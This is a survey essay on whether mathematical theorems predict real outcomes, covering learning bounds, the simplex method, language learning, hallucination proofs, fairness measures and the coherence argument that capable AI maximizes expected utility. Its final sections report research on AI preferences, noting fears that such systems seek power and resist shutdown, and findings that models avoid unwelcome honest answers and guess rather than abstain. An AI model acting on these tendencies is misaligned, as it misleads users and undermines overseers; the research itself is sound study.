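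Their answer builds on a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Solomonoff induction mixes the predictions of all possible computer programs, halving a program's weight for every extra bit of length. Suppose a 20-bit program predicts some sequence perfectly. Its weight is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, so the mixture gives the true sequence at least a millionth of the probability that this program does. Loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, so the mixture's total loss is at most 20 bits more than the program's, even after a billion predictions.

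Ebtekar and colleagues let the programs look up everything the learner can access. A prediction method that anyone can download then counts as short, even if its code is long. They prove that another method can do much better only if it contains information about the data that the learner couldn't have looked up.

This guarantees only that no available alternative is much better, so the predictions may still be wrong. Nobody can run the method, because it would need unlimited computation, and the evidence that current AI systems approximate it is preliminary. Still, the guarantee is a better response to the counting proof than pointing to past success. Doubt about relying on past success is also no reason to favor specialized methods, because it applies equally to the forecast that a general method will fail on the next problem.

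### More parameters than data

Another branch of learning theory proves guarantees that hold for every problem, as long as the training examples and the new cases come from the same source. These generalization bounds limit how much worse a method can do on new cases than on its training examples. In the simplest one, a method picks from H candidates using n examples. With probability 1 − δ, its error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on the examples by at most

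√[(ln H + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n].

A small gap between the error rates on training examples and new cases doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because the gap is no use if both rates are high. If labels are random, a method with few candidate rules will do equally badly on both.

The bound can be surprisingly strong. If someone uses 20,000 held-back examples to choose among 100 million models, the formula gives a gap of at most 2.4 percentage points with 99% probability. (Goldblum and colleagues give a slightly looser figure of 3.4.)

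The formula is useless for neural networks. In a 2017 study, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a network with about 1.65 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on 50,000 photos in ten categories. If each parameter takes up 32 bits, the network has about 2 to the power of 53 million possible settings. The formula then allows a gap of about 1,900 percentage points, even though no error rate can exceed 100%. Bounds based on a network's VC dimension, the largest number of examples it can fit whatever their labels, are also too large to be informative.

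Networks with more parameters than training examples often do very well on new cases, though many people had concluded that they would memorize their training data and do badly on anything else. That conclusion did not follow from the theorems, which gave no guarantee that such networks would succeed but did not predict that they would fail. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern called double descent, in which errors on new cases rise as a model becomes just large enough to fit its training data, then fall again as it grows further, whereas the conventional forecast was that they would keep rising.

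Zhang and colleagues showed that the problem was more than loose arithmetic. Their network labeled all its training photos correctly and got about 86% of new ones right, even without the usual measures to prevent overfitting. They then gave the photos random labels and trained the same network again. It still fitted the training set perfectly, which it could only do by memorizing. It got about 10% of new photos right, the same as guessing.

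Suppose a bound depends only on what the network is able to fit and on the number of examples. It has to cover both runs of the experiment. The gap was about 90 points with random labels, so no bound of this kind could promise less than 90 points, even though the actual gap with correct labels was only 14. Something about the data, or about which solution training finds, must explain the difference. (Goldblum and colleagues note that much simpler models behave the same way, so this is not peculiar to neural networks.)

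### Bounds that reward simple solutions

Newer bounds depend on the solution the network found. If someone can describe the trained network in K bits, using a code they chose before seeing the data, K × ln 2 can replace ln H in the formula, so the number of parameters no longer matters directly.

Suppose a network trained on the 50,000 correctly labeled photos can be compressed to 10,000 bits. The gap is then at most about 26 points, which is a loose but useful limit. A network that has memorized random labels can't be compressed this far, because given the photos it reproduces 50,000 random choices among ten categories, and recording those takes about 166,000 bits. The formula then allows a gap of 107 points, so it correctly gives no guarantee. Choosing the code in advance amounts to choosing an inductive bias, since the bound is only useful if good solutions are short in that code.

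In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy calculated meaningful bounds on overfitting for networks with many more parameters than examples, and Sanae Lotfi and colleagues did the same for large language models in 2024. Goldblum and colleagues used a compression bound to explain how networks designed for photographs could succeed on tables. But Ebtekar and colleagues also cite negative results, and consider it unclear whether bounds on overfitting explain the success of practical networks. Researchers calculate compression bounds after training a network, so the bounds are more useful for explaining its success than for forecasting it.

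This theory has changed how researchers think about model size. The traditional advice was to use a small model when data is scarce and a large one when it is plentiful. Goldblum and colleagues combined a small image network with a large one and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination did well on both small and large datasets, while each network alone did well on only one. A method can therefore be flexible enough for complicated problems without overfitting simple ones, as long as it prefers simple solutions.

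It is less clear why ordinary training finds simple solutions without being explicitly designed to. Part of the answer may be that they are easy to find by chance. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that a wide network with random weights is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute.

In *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026) study data with many input variables in which the answer depends on only a few hidden combinations of them. They prove that a certain kind of training finds those combinations, even in networks that can have infinitely many neurons. When there is one hidden combination, the error is roughly proportional to the number of input variables divided by the number of examples. The theorem covers networks with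 a single hidden layer and inputs that follow a bell curve, so applying it to a large language model would require another assumption.

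## Have proofs of impossibility or hardness foretold what algorithms cannot do?

The no-free-lunch theorems concern averages over all possible problems. Other theorems describe how an algorithm does on the hardest problems, or show that no algorithm can do a certain task. People have often used these other theorems to predict that a method would be slow or a goal unreachable. Some of these predictions failed badly, while others have held up for decades.

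### The simplex method

Suppose a bakery has limited flour, sugar and oven time, and must decide how much bread and cake to make. If its profit and its use of each resource are proportional to the amounts it makes, the problem is a linear program. The combinations that respect all the limits form a polygon, and one of its corners gives the highest profit. With more products, the polygon becomes a flat-sided shape in many dimensions. The simplex method, in use since 1948, starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a corner with higher profit until no neighboring corner improves on it.

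In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty found linear programs that force a simplex method to visit every corner. In a two-dimensional example, the goal is to make y as large as possible, with x between 0 and 1 and y between x/4 and 1 − x/4. The corners are (0, 0), (1, ¼), (1, ¾) and (0, 1). The best corner, (0, 1), is next to the starting corner, (0, 0). But a method that changes x whenever doing so helps will raise y from 0 to ¼, then ¾, then 1, taking 3 steps instead of 1. The version with d dimensions takes 2ᵈ − 1 steps, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 dimensions. At a million steps per second, that would take about 36 years.

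Researchers have since found similar examples for almost every major rule for choosing the next corner. Anyone who used them to predict that the simplex method would be slow on large problems would have been wrong. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, call the worst-case results misleading, because in practice the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. Methods that are provably fast on every linear program have existed since around 1980, but the simplex method remains one of the most popular.

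It took much longer to explain why the method is fast. Mathematicians first proved that it is fast on average for random linear programs, but real ones have a lot of structure that random ones lack. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis, which combines the two approaches. An opponent picks the hardest linear program they can, and then a small random amount is added to every number in it. Spielman and Teng proved that the expected running time is at most proportional to

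n⁸⁶ d⁵⁵ ÷ σ³⁰,

where n is the number of constraints, d the number of variables and σ the size of the noise. This grows far more slowly than 2ᵈ once problems are large enough, which suggests that the bad cases are fragile. As a point prediction it is useless. With 100 constraints, 50 variables and σ = 0.01, it gives a number with more than 300 digits, far worse than Klee and Minty's 10¹⁵. Bach and Huiberts reduced the bound on the number of steps to a multiple of d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4) ÷ √σ, or roughly 7 million in the same example if we ignore the unknown multiple. They also proved that no simplex method can depend much less on the noise.

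*Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) argues that even smoothed analysis explains real performance poorly. Usually less than 0.1% of the numbers in a real constraint table are nonzero, but smoothed analysis adds noise to all of them. If the noise affects only the nonzero numbers, some simplex methods still take exponentially many steps on Klee and Minty's example. The theory also implies that noisier data should make the method faster, but software manuals recommend entering data as precisely as possible. Adding noise to real data can also invalidate a solution. In one standard test problem, randomly changing the numbers in a constraint by 0.1% made the original solution violate it by 150% on average.

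Bach and colleagues instead began by reading the manuals and source code of leading programs and talking to their developers. These programs accept answers that break a constraint by about one part in a million, and they make small random changes to the problem before solving it. For a simplex method with these features, they proved that the expected number of steps grows only polynomially, as long as the problem is sensibly scaled. They checked the scaling assumption on standard collections of test problems. Their model isn't a full description of the software, because it uses exact arithmetic and a rule for choosing corners that is easy to analyze. But they based its main assumptions on observation, before proving the theorem.

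### Learning a language from examples

In 1967 Mark Gold proved a theorem about learning a language without corrections. A teacher secretly picks a language from a list that the learner knows, and reveals its sentences one by one, in any order, so that every sentence eventually appears. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is. The learner succeeds if it eventually guesses the right language and never changes its guess again.

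An example in which the "sentences" are whole numbers shows why this can be impossible. The possible languages are "all whole numbers," "0 and up," "−1 and up," "−2 and up," and so on. The teacher shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "0 and up." The learner must eventually guess this, because otherwise it would fail when that was the right answer. The teacher then shows −1 and continues upward until the learner guesses "−1 and up," then shows −2, and so on forever. Every whole number eventually appears, so the right answer is "all whole numbers," but the learner keeps returning to wrong guesses.

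Gold showed that the same problem affects even simple classes of artificial languages. Since parents seldom correct their children's grammar, some linguists and psychologists used his theorem to argue that children must be born with a grammar that rules out most possible languages. Gold himself had suggested that human languages might be a narrow class, but also that children might receive corrections that researchers hadn't noticed, or might not hear sentences in the worst possible order.

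Large language models now write grammatical sentences in dozens of languages after training mainly on text, with no built-in grammar. This refutes the broader forecast that no system could learn to use a human language from examples without one. Models still need an inductive bias, but it can be much more general than a grammar. The result doesn't show that children lack a built-in grammar, because the models are trained on vastly more words than any child hears.

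Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, showed how much the impossibility depends on the task. They kept Gold's teacher and his list of languages, but asked the learner to produce new sentences instead of naming the language. In the number example this is easy. Once the learner has seen 0, it can reply with any larger number that hasn't come up yet and never be wrong, even though it can't work out which language it is speaking. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can eventually do this for every list of infinite languages, even if the list itself never ends. At step t, their learner does the following:

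1. It takes the first t languages on the list and discards any that lack a sentence it has seen.
2. Of the rest, it keeps each language that lies entirely inside every earlier one that survived step 1.
3. It produces a new sentence from the last language it kept.

The true language survives step 1 once the learner has reached it on the list. If an earlier language doesn't contain all of the true one, the teacher will eventually show a sentence it lacks, and the learner will discard it. Once all such languages are gone, the true language also survives step 2. Any language the learner keeps after it on the list must lie inside it, so every sentence that language produces is correct.

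The drawback is that the learner may end up using only a small part of the language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) treats this as a trade-off between hallucination and "mode collapse," in which a model produces only a narrow range of outputs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem also sets no limit on how many examples the learner needs when the list is infinite, so it doesn't explain why real language models learn as fast as they do.

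### Is human-like AI too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, use a hardness theorem to make a forecast about AI. They imagine an engineer who can collect perfect examples of how people behave in different situations and wants a program of limited size that imitates them. The program only has to do slightly better than chance at choosing something a person might do. They argue that even then, no efficient method can find such a program.

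Their proof relies on another problem, which they call Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone has a source of examples labeled 0 or 1 and must find out which of two cases holds: either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, so it almost certainly has no fast solution. But a fast method for imitating people could solve it. We would give the method the labeled examples as if they were human behavior, then test the resulting program on new examples. If the program beat chance, the labels would be predictable.

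Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI system built "within the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to be like a human mind, or even one of its major abilities, such as language or reasoning. They described existing systems as decoys that seem human-like only because people don't test them rigorously enough.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the proof fails where it treats arbitrary examples as human behavior. Human behavior has a lot of structure (people playing chess nearly always make legal moves), so a method that imitates people doesn't have to work on every set of examples a computer could generate. If we replaced "human behavior" with "the labels in ImageNet," a large collection of photos, the same proof would show that no program can efficiently learn to label them, which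 neural networks were already doing well in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. So the theorem shows that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

The forecast has also come to look less plausible over time. By late 2026, AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Such ability doesn't make AI systems human-like, and they still make some mistakes that people wouldn't. But the theorem requires so little human-likeness that ordinary chatbots seem to meet its standard. A chatbot's reply to a question is usually something a person would say, which is almost never true of a random string of letters.

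Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem concerns how quickly the resources needed for learning grow as situations become more complex, so success in the situations tested so far doesn't contradict it. But that also means the theorem doesn't support a forecast about the next few decades. Their objection to claims that human-level AI is inevitable is stronger, since nobody has a method that is guaranteed to produce it. Still, the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that success is astronomically unlikely.

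### A code that no computer can learn to break

Guerzhoy mentions predicting the output of a one-time pad as a task that really is impossible to learn. The sender encrypts a message by shifting each letter a secret random number of places in the alphabet, using a new number for every letter. Suppose a spy intercepts KQB. Every three-letter message, including YES and NOT, has a set of shifts that turns it into KQB, and all these sets are equally likely, so the spy learns only the message's length.

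Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a one-time pad gives perfect secrecy when used correctly, and nobody has ever broken one used that way. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages in the 1940s, in a project later called Venona, but only because the Soviets had used some pages of their pads twice. Shannon's proof assumes that each page is used only once, so the theorem would lead us to expect this kind of failure.

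This forecast is much more reliable than the one about human-like AI because the pad's users can make the premise true. They generate the shifts at random, so every possible key is equally likely. By contrast, nobody designs human behavior to be as hard as possible to learn. The pad is also a rare real example of the patternless data that the no-free-lunch theorems depend on.

### Are hallucinations inevitable?

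Language models sometimes "hallucinate," meaning that they produce plausible falsehoods. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argued that no model can avoid this. Their proof lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines a "truth" that disagrees with the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
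|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| "Truth" | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list gets at least one question wrong, however long the list is. Xu and colleagues also prove that every model can be wrong infinitely often, by making the truth disagree with more models on each question. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes that models will always hallucinate on some questions, no matter how large or well trained they are.

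The proof shows that for any collection of models there is some imaginary world in which they all make mistakes. It doesn't show that we live in that world, because its facts are chosen to contradict the models' answers, while real facts, such as the capital of France, don't depend on what the models answer.

A language model that was wrong only about questions longer than a million words would make infinitely many errors, but hardly anyone would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki et al., 2025) proves that enough good data and suitable algorithms can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as we like.

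Bowen Xu, who did not help write the original proof, objects in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) that the proof treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer. He still thinks some hallucinations are unavoidable, because a useful system has to go beyond the cases it has seen and the future may not resemble the past. Unlike the original proof, this argument applies to the real world, but it gives no error rate.

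*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derived a numerical forecast for base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once. The share of facts seen once is a standard estimate of how often the next fact will be new. No pattern would let a model work out a stranger's birthday, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If the model has learned to produce birthdays about as confidently as the text does, it should therefore get at least about 20% of them wrong.

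This limit is more informative than the proof about imaginary worlds, because researchers can estimate it from the training data. It also fits common experience. When Kalai and colleagues asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. (One example like this doesn't test the predicted percentage.)

A model can avoid the limit by declining to answer, and further training can teach it to do so. OpenAI therefore argues in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, that hallucinations are not inevitable. It accepts that no model will ever answer every question correctly, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

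In practice, models often guess instead of declining to answer. Live in the Future, a technology site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly on a difficult knowledge test in April 2026, a record at the time. It could decline to answer, but it gave wrong answers to nearly nine in ten of the remaining questions, or more than a third of the whole test.

Kalai and colleagues blame hallucinations on the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses scores better than one that admits uncertainty. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 75% sure. They made the same case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy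 incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model still has to recognize when it is likely to be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that some methods detect unreliable answers by checking whether a model repeats the same answer, which misses consistent errors. Declining to answer too often also makes a model less useful. Bowen Xu points out that we wouldn't want a system to refuse to calculate 1 × 2 just because nobody had told it the answer.

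### Measures of fairness that conflict

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined a program that courts in Florida used to predict which defendants would reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company that made it replied that its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, then proved that a program generally cannot meet both standards of fairness.

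Suppose a bank uses a program to flag customers who will default on a loan. Its precision is the share of flagged customers who really would default. Its miss rate is the share of defaulters it fails to flag, and its false-positive rate is the share of reliable customers it flags by mistake. If p is a group's base rate, the share of its members who will default, these are related by

false-positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate).

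If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and miss rate, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the program makes no false accusations or catches nobody. With a precision of 70% and a miss rate of 30%, the numbers work out like this:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will default | 300 | 500 |
| Defaulters flagged | 210 | 350 |
| All customers flagged | 300 | 500 |
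| Reliable customers flagged | 90 of 700 | 150 of 500 |
| False-positive rate | 13% | 30% |

*Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) compares results like this to Arrow's theorem. But Arrow's theorem shows only that a conflict arises for some combination of preferences, while the conflict between fairness measures arises whenever base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, which is nearly always. It is therefore very safe to predict that no real program will make all three measures exactly equal.

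Many researchers and practitioners went further and concluded that they had to choose one measure of fairness and give up the others. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) question this in *The Possibility of Fairness*, because people in practice seldom need exact equality. In the bank example, suppose we accept differences of up to 10 percentage points. The program could then have precisions of 65% in the first group and 75% in the second, miss rates of 25% and 35%, and false-positive rates of about 17% and 22%, all within the limit. A more accurate program could meet a tighter limit. With a miss rate of 30% in both groups and precisions of 85% and 90%, the false-positive rates are about 5% and 8%.

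To measure how much tolerance helps in general, Bell and colleagues rounded all the rates to whole percentage points and counted the combinations that satisfy the formula. When they required exact equality, they found 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. Allowing differences of up to 10 points raised the number to 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, they still found many combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points. The totals depend on the rounding and include programs nobody would want to use, so they don't measure how likely a developer is to find a good one.

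Bell and colleagues also looked for solutions in real data on exams, loans, jobs and diabetes, with precision limited to 70%. Of 16 comparisons between groups, eight had a solution however many people the program was allowed to select. Another six had one only for some numbers of people. In the diabetes data, where 90% of the women and 45% of the men had the disease, there was a solution only if the program selected 5 to 10% of the patients. They found no solution in the remaining two comparisons. One of these compared rural and urban students on a German exam, where the outcome being predicted occurred for 27% of the rural students and 9% of the urban ones.

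These results probably make the problem look easier than it is, because Bell and colleagues used the actual outcomes to search for suitable groups of people. A bank has to decide before it knows who will default, and its customer data may not be good enough to find the same solution.

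## Are AI systems becoming expected utility maximizers?

The expected utility theorem describes people's choices poorly, but some researchers have used it to predict how advanced AI will behave. According to the coherence argument, a sufficiently capable AI system will act as an expected utility maximizer, because otherwise it would make choices that are worse by its own standards. The prediction matters for AI safety because many researchers expect such a system to seek power and resist being shut down.

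AI systems could still become expected utility maximizers even though people fail to, because developers can keep training a system until it stops making serious mistakes, which nobody can do with a person.

### Paying to go in circles

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed the argument in 2007, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Both used examples of circular preferences. In Omohundro's, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time taking taxis between them.

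An AI system with circular preferences could lose money. Suppose a shopping agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a cent each time to get what it prefers:

| Trade | Agent now has | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Apple | $10.00 |
| Pays to swap apple for banana | Banana | $9.99 |
| Pays to swap banana for carrot | Carrot | $9.98 |
| Pays to swap carrot for apple | Apple | $9.97 |

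After 333 rounds, the agent has the same apple and one cent. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. It liked every trade, but it would have done better by keeping its apple. No utility function fits its preferences, because the banana would need a higher number than the apple, the carrot a higher number than the banana, and the apple a higher number than the carrot.

Trading at inconsistent exchange rates also wastes resources. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples for nothing. Her mistake was to give four apples for each orange and then trade oranges away for fewer apples. If she trades at consistent rates, those rates work like utilities.

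Similar reasoning applies to probabilities. Suppose an agent thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and 70 cents for one that pays $1 on tails. Together the tickets cost $1.30 and always pay $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book.

The coherence argument generalizes from these examples. Its premises are that anyone who doesn't maximize expected utility can be led into a guaranteed loss, and that highly capable AI systems will avoid such losses. Its conclusion is that these systems will maximize expected utility. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he suggests that if an AI system is much smarter than we are, we may be unable to spot its remaining mistakes, so it will look coherent to us. He also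 stresses that the argument doesn't show which utility function the system would maximize.

### What the theorems leave out

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem proves the first part of this argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't show that an agent who breaks its axioms will lose anything. Dutch book theorems do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. To complete the argument, someone would need a money pump against each axiom, and money pumps depend on assumptions about how the agent handles a series of trades.

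Thornley focused on completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose a museum's AI agent has no preference between a painting and a manuscript. If it were indifferent, offering a dollar with the painting would make it choose the painting. But it may be unable to compare two such different things, in which case it would still have no preference after the dollar was added.

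This seems to leave the agent open to exploitation. It has the painting and a dollar, and a dealer offers the manuscript for both. The agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer what it has. The dealer then offers the painting alone for the manuscript, and the agent may accept again and end up a dollar poorer.

However, the agent doesn't have to make the second trade. It can follow the rule that it never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the painting and the dollar, it will refuse the painting alone. Thornley argued that this rule protects an agent from every money pump against completeness without ever making it act against its preferences. He assumed that the agent can plan ahead, knows which trades are coming, and has no circular preferences. Such an agent could be highly competent without maximizing expected utility.

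In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) suspects that the money pump argument for completeness still works if we only want to model an AI system's behavior, not how it decides. He doesn't develop this point. He sees a clearer gap in the case for continuity, the axiom that nothing is so bad that probabilities stop mattering. An agent that violates continuity might pay a cent to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and also a cent to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of it. This may be strange, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because each cent buys a reduction in risk.

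### Would an AI system avoid exploitation?

Bales also doubts that capable AI systems will always avoid exploitation. Company boards decide by majority vote, so their preferences can be circular, yet competition between companies hasn't eliminated majority voting. (This is weak evidence if real boards' preferences are as rarely circular as those of electorates.)

Exploitable preferences harm an AI system only if it is offered a series of trades that takes advantage of them. Someone who wants to cheat the system has easier methods, such as giving it false information, and these also work on perfect expected utility maximizers. Keeping preferences consistent across every possible situation also takes a lot of computation, and developers might gain more from improving the system's knowledge of a subject such as financial markets.

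Bales concludes that exploitation gives us reason to expect only a push toward expected utility maximization. The push should be strongest in situations that an AI system often meets, or where others are likely to exploit it. This directional prediction resembles what biologists found in foraging animals, since natural selection also does little to correct mistakes that barely reduce an animal's fitness.

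### Any behavior maximizes something

The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that the forecast may be empty, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. Bales illustrates this with an agent that pays a penny each time to trade an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. Its preferences aren't circular if it values a banana most during the first trade, a carrot most during the second, and an apple most during the third. More simply, any agent maximizes utility if we assign a utility of 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else.

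The money pump is a problem only for an agent that cares about fruit and money and doesn't value the trading itself. So to make a forecast, we have to limit what the utility function can contain, just as researchers who model drivers have to limit the weights they give to streets. The theorem can't supply these limits. Bales suggests finding them by studying how developers train current systems, or by assuming that AI systems will have fairly simple goals. He also notes that knowing this much about a system's goals may be more useful than expected utility theory.

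### A proof of the opposite

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that large language models can't become expected utility maximizers. A language model's answer depends on the probability it gives each possible next word, and Goldstein says that choosing the most likely answer is different from choosing the best option.

Suppose we ask a model to choose between A and B, between B and C, and between A and C, each in a new conversation. The model is uncertain which ranking its answers should follow:

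| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

The rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 60%, as do those that put B above C and those that put C above A. A model that always gives its most likely answer will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. This is Condorcet's paradox, with possible rankings in place of voters. If the model instead picks each answer at random with these probabilities, its three choices will form a cycle 28% of the time.

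A model's stated probabilities can conflict in the same way. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and the model is uncertain between three views of how likely they are:

| View | Weight | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Its most likely answers are 30% for A and 40% for B. But when we ask about "A or B," views 2 and 3 agree, so it answers 30%, less than its 40% for B alone. Goldstein shows how a casino could use these answers to win $40 from the model whatever happens.

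The coherence argument predicts that AI systems will become harder to exploit as they improve, while Goldstein's proof predicts that systems based on next-word prediction will stay exploitable. He suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI system. The mathematics behind the two forecasts doesn't conflict, because each forecast depends on a different assumption linking the mathematics to real systems.

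Goldstein assumes that a model's probabilities fit together across related questions, and that it is uncertain enough about which ranking to follow. The second assumption is questionable. If one ranking had a probability above 50%, the most likely answers would always follow it and could never form a cycle. Even a very uncertain model might not produce cycles, since large electorates seldom produce them even when voters disagree about who is best. Goldstein argues that training discourages extreme probabilities, but he leaves open how often models' choices are circular. He also accepts that a model can stay consistent within a single conversation, where it can see its earlier answers.

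### Do more capable models have fewer cycles?

In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have coherent preferences by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, which a utility function could represent. Some preferences were disturbing, such as valuing the lives of people from some countries above those of people from others.

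However, the models only stated their preferences and never had to act on them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, including Goldstein (2026), studied revealed preferences, meaning preferences inferred from choices that the chooser then has to carry out. They gave 20 models from ten companies pairs of Quora questions or pairs of work tasks from 44 occupations. Each model picked one of the pair and then had to start on it. The researchers cut the work tasks short, but the models didn't know this would happen.

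The models had many preferences in common. All 20 tended to avoid recommending products and answering questions where an honest reply would be unwelcome. Nearly all of them had the same favorite kind of question, which the researchers had designed to elicit the sort of essay models write when they can choose any topic. In a separate experiment, most chose the shorter of two tasks more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative. Wang and colleagues argue that developers probably didn't train these preferences on purpose, since many customers want AI to do tedious work.

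Researchers measured coherence by counting how often a model's choices among three options formed a cycle. Random choices would form one 25% of the time. A rate close to zero therefore rules out random choice and means that a simple money pump would seldom work, but it doesn't show that the model maximizes expected utility. People who make Allais's choices, for example, can have transitive preferences and still violate the independence axiom.

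More capable models had fewer cycles. For the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the share of cycles was −0.67, and the work tasks showed a similar trend. But part of the trend may be due to position bias, a tendency to pick the first or second option regardless of what it is. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the weakest models in the study, had odds of 257 to 1 of picking the first of two equally attractive work tasks. Because the researchers shuffled the order of the options, a model that always picks the first one is effectively choosing at random.

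When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation for questions weakened only slightly, to −0.60. For work tasks it fell to −0.25 and was no longer statistically significant, although only 13 models were left. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results, because preferences that depend on the order of the options are incoherent whatever the reason. That choice is right if we want to know whether someone could exploit the models. But weaker models might have more cycles mainly because of position bias, and losing that bias would be a much smaller change than developing a stable set of goals.

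### Better options that lose

Coherent preferences should also extend to new cases. If a model prefers a mediocre generator to a bicycle, it should prefer an excellent generator to the bicycle too. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, and asked models to choose between every version and 30 unrelated outcomes. They asked each model every question 20 times.

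A model passed a comparison only if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. If it chose the seven versions at different rates, and the order of those rates was random, it would pass once in 5,040 attempts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each model passed, with and without a chance to reason in writing before it answered.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
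|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Coherence didn't rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0% without reasoning. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a lot, but it made little difference to Opus 4.6 and Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it. The large gains may therefore be specific to OpenAI's models.

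The models picked the better of two versions of the same outcome about 97% of the time, but their choices became inconsistent when they compared those versions with something unrelated.

The test is strict in that a single small dip counts as a failure, even if the model generally chooses better versions more often, as most did. But a model that always chooses the bicycle, however good the generator is, also passes, so a high score rules out reversals without showing that the model responds to quality. The results for Opus 4.6 changed very little from the worst version to the best, which may partly explain its high scores.

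### Preferences that don't motivate

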